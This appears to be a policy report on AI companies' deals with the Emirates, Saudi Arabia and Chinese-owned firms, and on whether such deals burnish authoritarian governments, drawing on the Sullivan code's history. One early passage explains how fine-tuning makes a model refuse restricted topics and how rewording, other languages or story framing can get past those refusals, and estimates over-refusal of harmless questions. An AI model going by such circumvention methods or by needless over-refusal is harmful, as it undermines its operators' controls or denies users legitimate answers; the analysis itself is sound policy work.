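Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An anonymous source who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this does not show that OpenAI agreed to it.

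OpenAI also plans to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the Emirates, with changes where local law prohibits certain content. It says it will tell users when a request has triggered a restriction. This commitment resembles the notices on Google.cn and is the clearest protection for ordinary users in any of the reported terms.

A notice appears only when the model declines to answer, so someone who asks about a jailed activist and gets only the prosecution's side would not see one. The reported plan is for the global version. It is unclear whether the government's version would carry notices, or whether officials would build that version into services the public uses.

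OpenAI would not train a new model for the Emirates, which would cost too much. It would adjust an existing one through post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. One common form, fine-tuning, works roughly like this:

1. The developer's staff write questions on a restricted subject along with the answers they want. For a question about a banned political group, the answer might be a polite refusal.
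2. The developer measures how likely the model is to give each of those answers, then changes its parameters slightly to make them more likely.
3. After many examples, the model also tends to refuse similar questions that nobody wrote down.

The developer can add a separate filter that checks questions and answers, or standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

A developer can't list every forbidden question, so it has to rely on the model to generalize from examples, and the model will answer some forbidden questions and refuse some permitted ones. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to say, but much of what it learned earlier remains in its parameters. A user who asks in another language, or requests a short story based on the same events, may still get the facts. If a model refuses 98 percent of forbidden questions and each attempt is independent, someone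 who tries 20 different wordings has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting at least one answer. A user who learns from each refusal should do better.

Mistaken refusals could affect far more people than intended ones. For example, users might ask a million questions a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden. If the model blocked 980 of those and mistakenly refused 1 percent of the harmless questions, it would refuse 9,990 harmless questions, and 91 percent of its refusals would be errors. A student asking about French trade unions might be refused an answer. The developer could make the model less cautious, but then more forbidden answers would get through, and the government is more likely to complain about those.

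Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because dissidents can share small uncensored models that run on a phone. That would help people who are determined to get an answer. But most of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment did not look for foreign news even when access was free, so a restriction that some people get around can still keep information from most people.

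A political slant would be harder to detect than a refusal. Researchers could look for a slant by asking the global and government versions the same questions and comparing the answers, but they would need access to the government's version.

### The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. The contracts are unpublished, but the state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes their purposes:

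- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models throughout its operations.
- Mubadala, a state investment company, will use them to find investments and assess risks.
- The Abu Dhabi government will convert some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years helping OpenAI bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

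Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the permit project is already running on food imports. Officials can trace each of the system's assessments to a particular rule, and they make the final decision. These safeguards are worthwhile for importers, who could find out exactly why an application had failed.

However, they ensure only that officials apply the rules correctly. If Abu Dhabi used the same system for permits to hold public meetings or publish newspapers, it would help officials enforce repressive rules faster and more consistently. Nobody has announced such a plan. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that only one pilot exists and that the announcement doesn't give the number of services to follow. According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu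 Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the department in charge plans to make AI agents part of its workforce, so it presumably intends to go well beyond food.

The models for ADNOC and the permit project run on chips inside the Emirates. The official account describes the permit project's computing as OpenAI's own local service, which suggests that OpenAI will see more of how officials use its models than it would if G42 ran them alone. The published terms cover where the computing happens, but not where OpenAI keeps records of users' requests or what it would do if the security services demanded them. Emirati users should want to know these two things first, given what happened to Yahoo's and Telenor's customers.

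### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft has the most detailed known agreement with an Emirati company, G42. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft 2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between the companies, which they drafted in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

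The text is unpublished. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its investments in the Emirates, lists its subjects: responsible AI, data protection, checks on who the customers are, export controls and other limits on passing on technology, and the security of both computer systems and buildings. Chavez collected further details from public statements and news reports:

- A joint committee should meet every quarter to review risks and check that both companies are keeping their promises.
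- G42 has to identify its customers and exclude Chinese ones.
- Microsoft has considered isolating its advanced chips and model parameters inside the data centre, in what it calls a vault within a vault.
- If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

The agreement is much firmer than anything OpenAI has disclosed about Stargate UAE, because it provides for regular checks, penalties and arbitration in a neutral place. But only the companies that signed it can use the arbitration, so if a ministry used Microsoft's cloud to search people's private messages, those people would presumably have no claim.

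Both governments oversee how the companies carry out the agreement, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). The Emirati government can sensibly help keep chips away from China, but it is a poor choice to oversee any condition meant to protect Emiratis from their own government.

The agreement also seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres, so it would probably not apply to surveillance work G42 did with another supplier's technology. Microsoft bans mass surveillance on its own cloud everywhere, including the Emirates, but it would have the same trouble spotting a breach there as it had with Unit 8200.

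Microsoft's first American export licences let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into the Emirates. New licences in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. The actual number of chips in this second batch is smaller, because Microsoft was counting in A100s but shipping the much more powerful GB300. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the batch as more than 60,000 chips. Microsoft uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to public and private customers.

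### Whom the conditions protect

These conditions can be sorted by who would suffer if someone broke them. If G42 let a Chinese company use its chips, that might weaken American security, but people in Abu Dhabi would hardly notice. Critics would suffer if a ministry used the same chips to identify them.

| Condition | Where it applies | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding Chinese customers | Microsoft–G42 agreement | The United States |
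| Cybersecurity and export controls | Microsoft–G42 agreement | The United States and Microsoft, though good security also keeps hackers from residents' data |
| No Chinese technology or staff, records of use, American inspections | Expected in US export licences | The United States |
| Data protection and responsible AI | Microsoft–G42 agreement | Possibly residents, but the wording is unpublished |
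| Telling users when local law blocks an answer | OpenAI's plan for the global ChatGPT | Residents |
| Tracing decisions to a rule, with officials deciding | Abu Dhabi permit project | People who apply for permits |

The row on data protection and responsible AI is the hardest to judge. "Responsible AI" could mean testing a medical chatbot for errors or banning political profiling. Microsoft could clarify the term by publishing that part of the agreement, which should not reveal how it guards its chips.

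The conditions protecting American security are specific because the US government insisted on them. It worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei and could refuse to license the chips. Emirati residents had no comparable representative in the negotiations. Export licences could protect them if officials included a ban on using the chips for political surveillance. Chavez similarly recommends that the United States consider the intended use of exported AI, treat mass surveillance as a potentially unacceptable risk, and ask for a written promise of civilian use. But such conditions have had less force in the Emirates since July 2026, when the United States stopped requiring individual licences for government agencies and approved companies there, although the exemption may have its own conditions.

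Even less is public about deals in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, a company owned by the state's investment fund. In May 2025, Amazon and Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". Nvidia agreed to supply a first batch of 18,000 chips for Humain's data centres. By October 2025, neither deal had a published security agreement like Microsoft's, or any published agreement on human rights. Humain would own and operate everything in the Nvidia deal, so Nvidia would see very little after delivery.

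### Chinese companies that buy from abroad

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 goes further than blocking a country's internet addresses. It bars any customer whose ownership, direct or indirect, puts it under control from an unsupported region such as China. Majority ownership is one way to meet that test. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80 percent of a games studio. The Chinese company's share of the studio is only 48 percent (60 percent of 80 percent), but it controls the holding company, which controls the studio. The studio would therefore probably lose access.

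The ban also covers customers who reach Anthropic's models through another firm's cloud, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had already blocked access from China in 2024, so only the ownership test was new, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Few rules of this kind have a known cost, but an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue from this one at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and admitted that some of the business would probably go to competitors.

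Anthropic justifies its ownership rule by citing the risk that Beijing could compel a subsidiary to share data, and the risk of distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The rule applies based on where a customer's owners are based, regardless of what the customer does. It stops a Chinese-owned games studio from using Anthropic's models but doesn't stop a security agency in a repressive country where Anthropic offers its services.

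In July 2026 the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal because American controls apply to particular buyers and places, and Singapore is not restricted.

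OpenAI said that it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said. Google said that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong and that its policy forbids distillation. It also stressed its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). One supplier, apparently OpenAI, had suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. The suspensions are evidence that monitoring can catch some misuse, but also that the risk was real.

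OpenAI's argument has merit, because most work at a Singapore subsidiary is presumably ordinary business, and OpenAI can read the requests if it suspects otherwise. Anthropic worries about what happens to the answers afterwards, which no supplier can see. An employee could send a useful result to the parent company in Hangzhou, which could not easily refuse an order from Chinese intelligence.

The choice between the two policies probably matters little to dissidents in China, because the police there can use Chinese models. It matters more for competition between American and Chinese developers, which was Anthropic's main concern.

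### Taking the Gulf's money

Anthropic has been less strict about its investors. In a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

Amodei's main reason was the cost of competing. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that he was not thrilled, but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). His one limit was to accept only "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment"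 (quoted in Benzinga), so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, then joined two of Anthropic's funding rounds. The first raised $30 billion in February 2026, and the second raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. The Intercept thinks MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited, because it bought in late.

The Intercept mainly criticises who runs MGX. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser who also chairs G42. Journalists and researchers have linked him to the hacking and surveillance of dissidents. For example, an engineer who worked at G42 at the time told Wired that AI analysed all chats on the messaging app ToTok for anything the government considered suspicious. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment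 made Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more cynical than sincere.

The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. If so, MGX is an Anthropic customer as well as an investor. The records can't show what anyone used Claude for, and it may have been routine office work. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei anticipated some of this criticism in the memo. He conceded that the money would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic, but he dismissed the charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" that came from commentators who misunderstood the issues. He dismissed it too quickly, because the soft power he conceded is itself a serious objection. A company that hopes for more money in the next round may avoid offending an investor, even one that has no special rights and can't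 give it orders.

Amodei's argument about the frontier is harder to dismiss. MGX has also backed Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI, so Anthropic could not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry by refusing its money. Refusing might only have left Anthropic with less to spend than its competitors. But any of those competitors could make the same argument. It also depends on how much of the $95 billion came from MGX, because Anthropic could probably have raised a small share elsewhere.

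MGX had gained about $20 billion from Anthropic's stock market debut by November 2026, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also lists it among the big winners. Amodei was therefore right that the deal would enrich the emirate's rulers. The listing may at least reduce their soft power over Anthropic, since the company can now raise money from the public.

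Sales and investment are more closely linked at OpenAI. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders rather than to the company. When OpenAI signed the Abu Dhabi agreements a year later, it was seeking a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). A company in that position would find it awkward to argue with Emirati officials about what its chatbot may say. Chavez warned in 2025 that American firms might act differently on human rights to protect their access to Gulf money and markets, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so.

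### The companies compared

Microsoft has the most developed system of checks in the Gulf, and Anthropic has the strictest rule on Chinese customers. None of the companies has publicly named an outside body to check whether Gulf governments use its AI against critics. The Global Network Initiative assesses Microsoft and Google, but mainly on how they handle government demands for censorship and users' data.

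| Company | Where it sells | Whom or what it refuses | What it publishes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Emirates, partly through G42; some Chinese-owned firms in Singapore | Users in mainland China | Announcements and reports on abuse, but no Emirati contract | OpenAI itself |
| Microsoft | The Emirates, partly through G42; eligible businesses in China as of 2024 | Mass surveillance of civilians; Chinese customers of G42 | The subjects of the G42 agreement and its chip numbers, but not the text | A joint committee with G42; both governments; the Global Network Initiative |
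| Anthropic | The Emirates, at least through Microsoft's cloud | Firms under Chinese control, wherever they operate | The ownership rule, but not how it verifies ownership | Anthropic itself |
| Google | Hong Kong and Singapore, including Chinese-owned firms | Distillation of its models | Its policy against distillation | Google itself; the Global Network Initiative |
| Amazon and Nvidia | Saudi Arabia, with Humain | Whatever US export rules forbid | The size of the investment or first delivery, but no security or human rights terms | The US government, through export licences |

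## Does a company's presence make a government look respectable?

Critics often object that a famous company makes a monarchy look respectable by signing a contract with it. In the earlier calculation, *L* stood for the resulting harm and had an invented value. The objection combines three claims that need different evidence: that people in the country come to think better of their government, that foreigners do, and that the company's code of conduct makes politicians in its home country less willing to take stronger measures.

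### How Abu Dhabi presented the OpenAI agreements

On 2 November 2026 the Emirati state news agency reported that Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and watched the signing of the four agreements. The agency called the ADNOC deal a "landmark" and said the emirate aimed to become the world's first fully "AI-native" government. Altman said in a statement that "Abu Dhabi and the UAE are setting a bold, global standard" and described OpenAI's support as "anchored in a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". The agency's report, as Gulf News printed it, did not mention surveillance or free expression.

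Emirati newspapers mostly repeated this account. The Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm also credited the agency, and Al Bayan, another Arabic daily, used an identical headline about the prince meeting Altman. The next day, *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argued that "advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another". Altman's praise also reached readers abroad when Stanciuc quoted it in a European technology publication.

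The government had used Altman's visits this way before. *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), on the president's own website, connects a September 2025 meeting with him to the country's "global leadership" in AI. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, written for Americans by the UAE Embassy in Washington, cites the July 2026 export exemption and a new joint military task force on AI as signs of the Emirates' "standing" as a trusted partner. Both came from the American government, which can presumably confer more respectability than any company.

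The political scientist Alexander Dukalskis says in *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about his book *Making the World Safe for Dictatorship*, that autocratic rulers believe a good image abroad helps them keep power at home. They can cite that image as proof that they govern well, and it makes exiled critics less believable. His evidence includes lobbying contracts that American law requires agents of foreign governments to disclose, interviews with journalists in China and many hours of propaganda videos.

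Dukalskis sorts this work by audience, either the general public or an elite, and by whether the government promotes itself or obstructs its critics. In *How dictatorships manage their image* he gives the example of apartheid South Africa, which paid lobbyists, took opinion-formers on tours and secretly tried to buy a newspaper. Obstruction can be violent. He has recorded 1,177 cases between 1991 and 2019 in which authoritarian states targeted exiled dissidents. The OpenAI ceremony was promotion, and it could reach the general public through newspapers as well as the investors and officials who follow such deals.

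SMEX, a digital rights group that works on the Middle East, likewise thinks that Gulf states use partnerships with foreign technology companies to expand their soft power. All this is good evidence that governments want prestige and think companies can supply some of it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone is impressed, because a government can pay for flattering coverage for years without checking whether it works.

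### Do foreign audiences believe it?

The best evidence on foreign audiences comes from the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar, another Gulf monarchy. Critics called the tournament "sportswashing", the use of sport to clean up a government's reputation. *The limits of sportswashing* (Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment in Britain, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania and Sweden during the three weeks before the tournament. The main analysis covers 14,017 people.

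Each person read one of three short texts, chosen at random. One gave neutral facts about the tournament, another described Qatar's human rights record, and the third praised its efficient organisation. People then rated three statements from 1 to 7: that giving Qatar the tournament was reasonable, that Qatar would organise it well, and that Qatar's reputation would improve. The researchers combined the ratings into one score.

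People who read about efficiency rated Qatar almost three quarters of a point higher than those who read about human rights. This gap is about 0.6 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 1.18 points), which is large for a single paragraph of text. Compared with the neutral text, the human rights text lowered scores by more than the efficiency text raised them.

However, the score is a loose measure of legitimacy, because someone could expect good stadiums and a better reputation for Qatar while thinking its government had no right to rule. The researchers also could not tell how long the effect lasted, and no participant read the praise and the criticism together, as newspaper readers often do.

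The texts had less effect in Germany and Sweden, where around 90 percent of people already had a poor opinion of human rights in Qatar. They had more effect in Romania and Hungary, where the media are less diverse. Gerschewski and colleagues suspect that people who have already heard the criticism are harder to sway in either direction. The study covered only eight countries, so the researchers cannot rule out other explanations.

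Christian Gläßel, Adam Scharpf and Pearce Edwards surveyed more than 2,000 Germans just before the tournament opened and again just after, before Germany's first match could affect anyone's mood. They report in *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, that the opening did not change Germans' views of Qatar's international influence, technological progress or treatment of workers. People became somewhat more positive about the situation of women there.

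The same Germans grew more sympathetic to the Arab world in general, more critical of how German media covered Qatar, and more opposed to boycotts of autocratic hosts. So Qatar may have gained something even though most opinions of Qatar itself stayed the same. A before-and-after survey cannot separate the effect of the ceremony from that of other news that week, but the researchers saw a similar turn against the media on X and in Google searches.

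These results apply only partly to AI contracts. Billions of people watch a World Cup, but few outside the industry will read about software for food import permits. If hosting the World Cup barely changes Germans' opinion of Qatar, an agreement with OpenAI is unlikely to change their opinion of Abu Dhabi. Investors, engineers and foreign officials do read about such agreements, but these surveys did not measure their opinions separately. An official deciding whether to license chips, or an engineer considering a job in Abu Dhabi, might take OpenAI's presence as a sign that someone has already vetted the government.

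A closer test would describe the same permit system to different groups of people, naming OpenAI as the supplier to some and a little-known Chinese company to others. The difference in their opinions of the Emirati government would measure what OpenAI's name adds. The decision to stay or leave should depend on that difference, because Abu Dhabi could hold a similar ceremony with another supplier. If a rival's signature would bring two thirds as much prestige, OpenAI's refusal would prevent only about 3 of the 10 units assigned to *L* in the earlier example.

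### Does foreign approval help a government at home?

Schmidt reports that in April 1981 South Africa's prime minister, P.W. Botha, told the press that his government had made the country "one of the best countries to reside and invest in". This may have reassured the white voters who kept him in office, but it understandably did not reassure Schmidt's black interviewees, who had to carry passes. Ben Motsuenyane, the only African manager at the mining company Anglo American, told her that as far as black people were concerned there had been "absolutely no change". He thought Americans had been "hoodwinked".

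The same may be true in the Emirates, where a jailed activist's family will not think better of the government because Altman praised it. People with no such experience are more likely to be persuaded, especially because they seldom see criticism in the local press. The stronger effects in Romania and Hungary also suggest this, but both countries have far more press freedom than the Emirates, and their people were judging a foreign government rather than their own. Opinion polls would not settle the matter either, because people who can go to prison for what they post online may not tell a pollster what they think.

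A government can also become more popular because the product works. Essaid reported four days after the signing that the permit system would cut processing times from days to minutes. An importer who gets an answer that fast may well think better of the government, whichever company built the system. The faster service benefits users and may also win the rulers support, but that support would not come from the prestige of OpenAI's name.

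### Did Sullivan's code delay American sanctions?

Black trade unionists in South Africa suspected that Sullivan's code was meant mainly for an audience in the United States. A spokesman for the motor workers' union told Schmidt that it was "just a means of taking pressure off the American multinationals". The companies did use it to relieve that pressure. When Multinational Monitor asked the largest American industrial companies about South Africa in 1985, most of those with business there were quick to mention that they had signed the code and earned high ratings. The magazine thought signing defused public anger and headed off the economic retaliation that other companies often suffered.

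American officials also saw the code as a substitute for law. In 1984 Congress was considering the Solarz-Gray proposal, which would have made much of the code compulsory and banned new American investment in South Africa, with fines of up to $1 million. That March the secretary of state, George Shultz, told executives that many Americans wanted to punish South Africa, and urged companies that had not adopted the code to do so "without delay". The Heritage Foundation concluded that his department hoped to make the proposal unnecessary by getting every company to sign voluntarily, but only five had joined since the previous year's report.

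President Reagan went further on 9 September 1985. Congress had nearly finished a sanctions bill, but he said he would have to veto it as it stood and announced an executive order instead. In his remarks (Reagan Library, 1985), he praised Sullivan's code for setting "the highest standards of labor practices" and asked all American companies to join it. The order had its own fair employment principles, and a company with more than 25 employees in South Africa that did not follow them by the end of the year would lose the US government's help with exports.

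In talking points archived by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the administration described the principles as similar to Sullivan's and gave the goal as "to maintain voluntarism". The order left out the bill's provisions for implementing the labour standards, according to a White House memo from the Reagan Library comparing the two.

Walter Fauntroy, who represented the District of Columbia in Congress, thought the order was a decoy. In *Fauntroy Calls Reagan's Sanctions "Illusory"* (1985), a press release from the same day, he complained that Reagan had only "faint praise" for the Sullivan Principles and refused to make them mandatory, though by his count 380 members of the House and 80 senators had voted to do so.

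Congress did not impose its own sanctions until October 1986, thirteen months after the order. The order may have caused some of that delay, but besides the employment rules, it restricted loans to the South African government and some computer exports. A senator who wanted to avoid a fight with the president could have pointed to any of these measures. It is even harder to say whether Congress would have acted before 1985 without the code, because the revolt that began in September 1984 did so much to change American opinion.

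There is also evidence that the code increased the pressure. Investors were already using its annual grades to choose shares, and the Heritage Foundation found that companies with failing grades often received many questions about South Africa. Twenty-four states and localities were considering 66 divestment bills in 1984. The foundation disliked both the bills and the grading, so it had a reason to exaggerate the connection between them, but Sullivan's conduct supports its account. He said, "I'm not here to keep American companies in South Africa," and he testified in favour of a compulsory code with penalties and joined a campaign to end American bank loans to the country.

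Some state politicians wrote the code into law, as Connecticut's had by 1984, because they hoped to avoid complete divestment. These laws protected companies with good grades but left the others exposed to divestment. On balance, the code probably gave companies some extra time, most plausibly in 1985, but it also gave their critics a new list of offenders each year. An AI usage policy without published results would give a company the same excuse but give its critics no comparable evidence.

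### Can a code, or public criticism, change the effect?

A code can make a customer look better than the sale alone would, because it implies that the company has standards and that the customer meets them. In Abu Dhabi, Altman spoke of a "shared" commitment to responsible innovation, which credited the government with OpenAI's values. In *The Authoritarian Resurgence in World Politics*, an interview by Konstantin Kipp (2025), Dukalskis and fellow political scientist Alexander Cooley argue that autocracies now capture norms that liberal democracies created and use them for their own ends. Autocracies can easily do this with the language of responsible AI. SMEX describes how an internet governance conference in Riyadh produced a declaration on responsible AI, although Saudi Arabia has used spyware against activists.

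The wording of the code probably matters. A government can easily endorse "responsible innovation", but a published rule that its police may not use the product to identify critics would remind readers that the police might do so. Such a rule would have a somewhat similar effect to the human rights text in the Qatar experiment. This may be one reason the Gulf agreements contain so few public conditions of this kind, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep contracts secret.

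A company could go further and criticise the government openly. The Qatar experiment suggests this could outweigh the prestige of the deal among foreigners who had heard little about the country's abuses. Criticism would have less effect on people who already knew about them, and the German survey suggests some audiences may turn against the critics. Inside the country the effect would probably be small, because local newspapers that reprint the state agency's account of a signing are unlikely to print the company's complaint.

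Criticism can also become another form of cover if the company keeps selling. When the companies that had signed Sullivan's principles agreed to lobby against apartheid, Multinational Monitor called the new rule a "public-relations weapon" in the companies' fight against disinvestment. Sullivan's own criticism was more believable because he had set a 1987 deadline.

A company unwilling to criticise a customer can at least avoid praising it. OpenAI could have supplied the permit system without sending its chief executive to a ceremony with the crown prince or giving the state news agency a quote. Abu Dhabi might have bargained harder over the price and would still have announced the deal, but without OpenAI's endorsement of the government.
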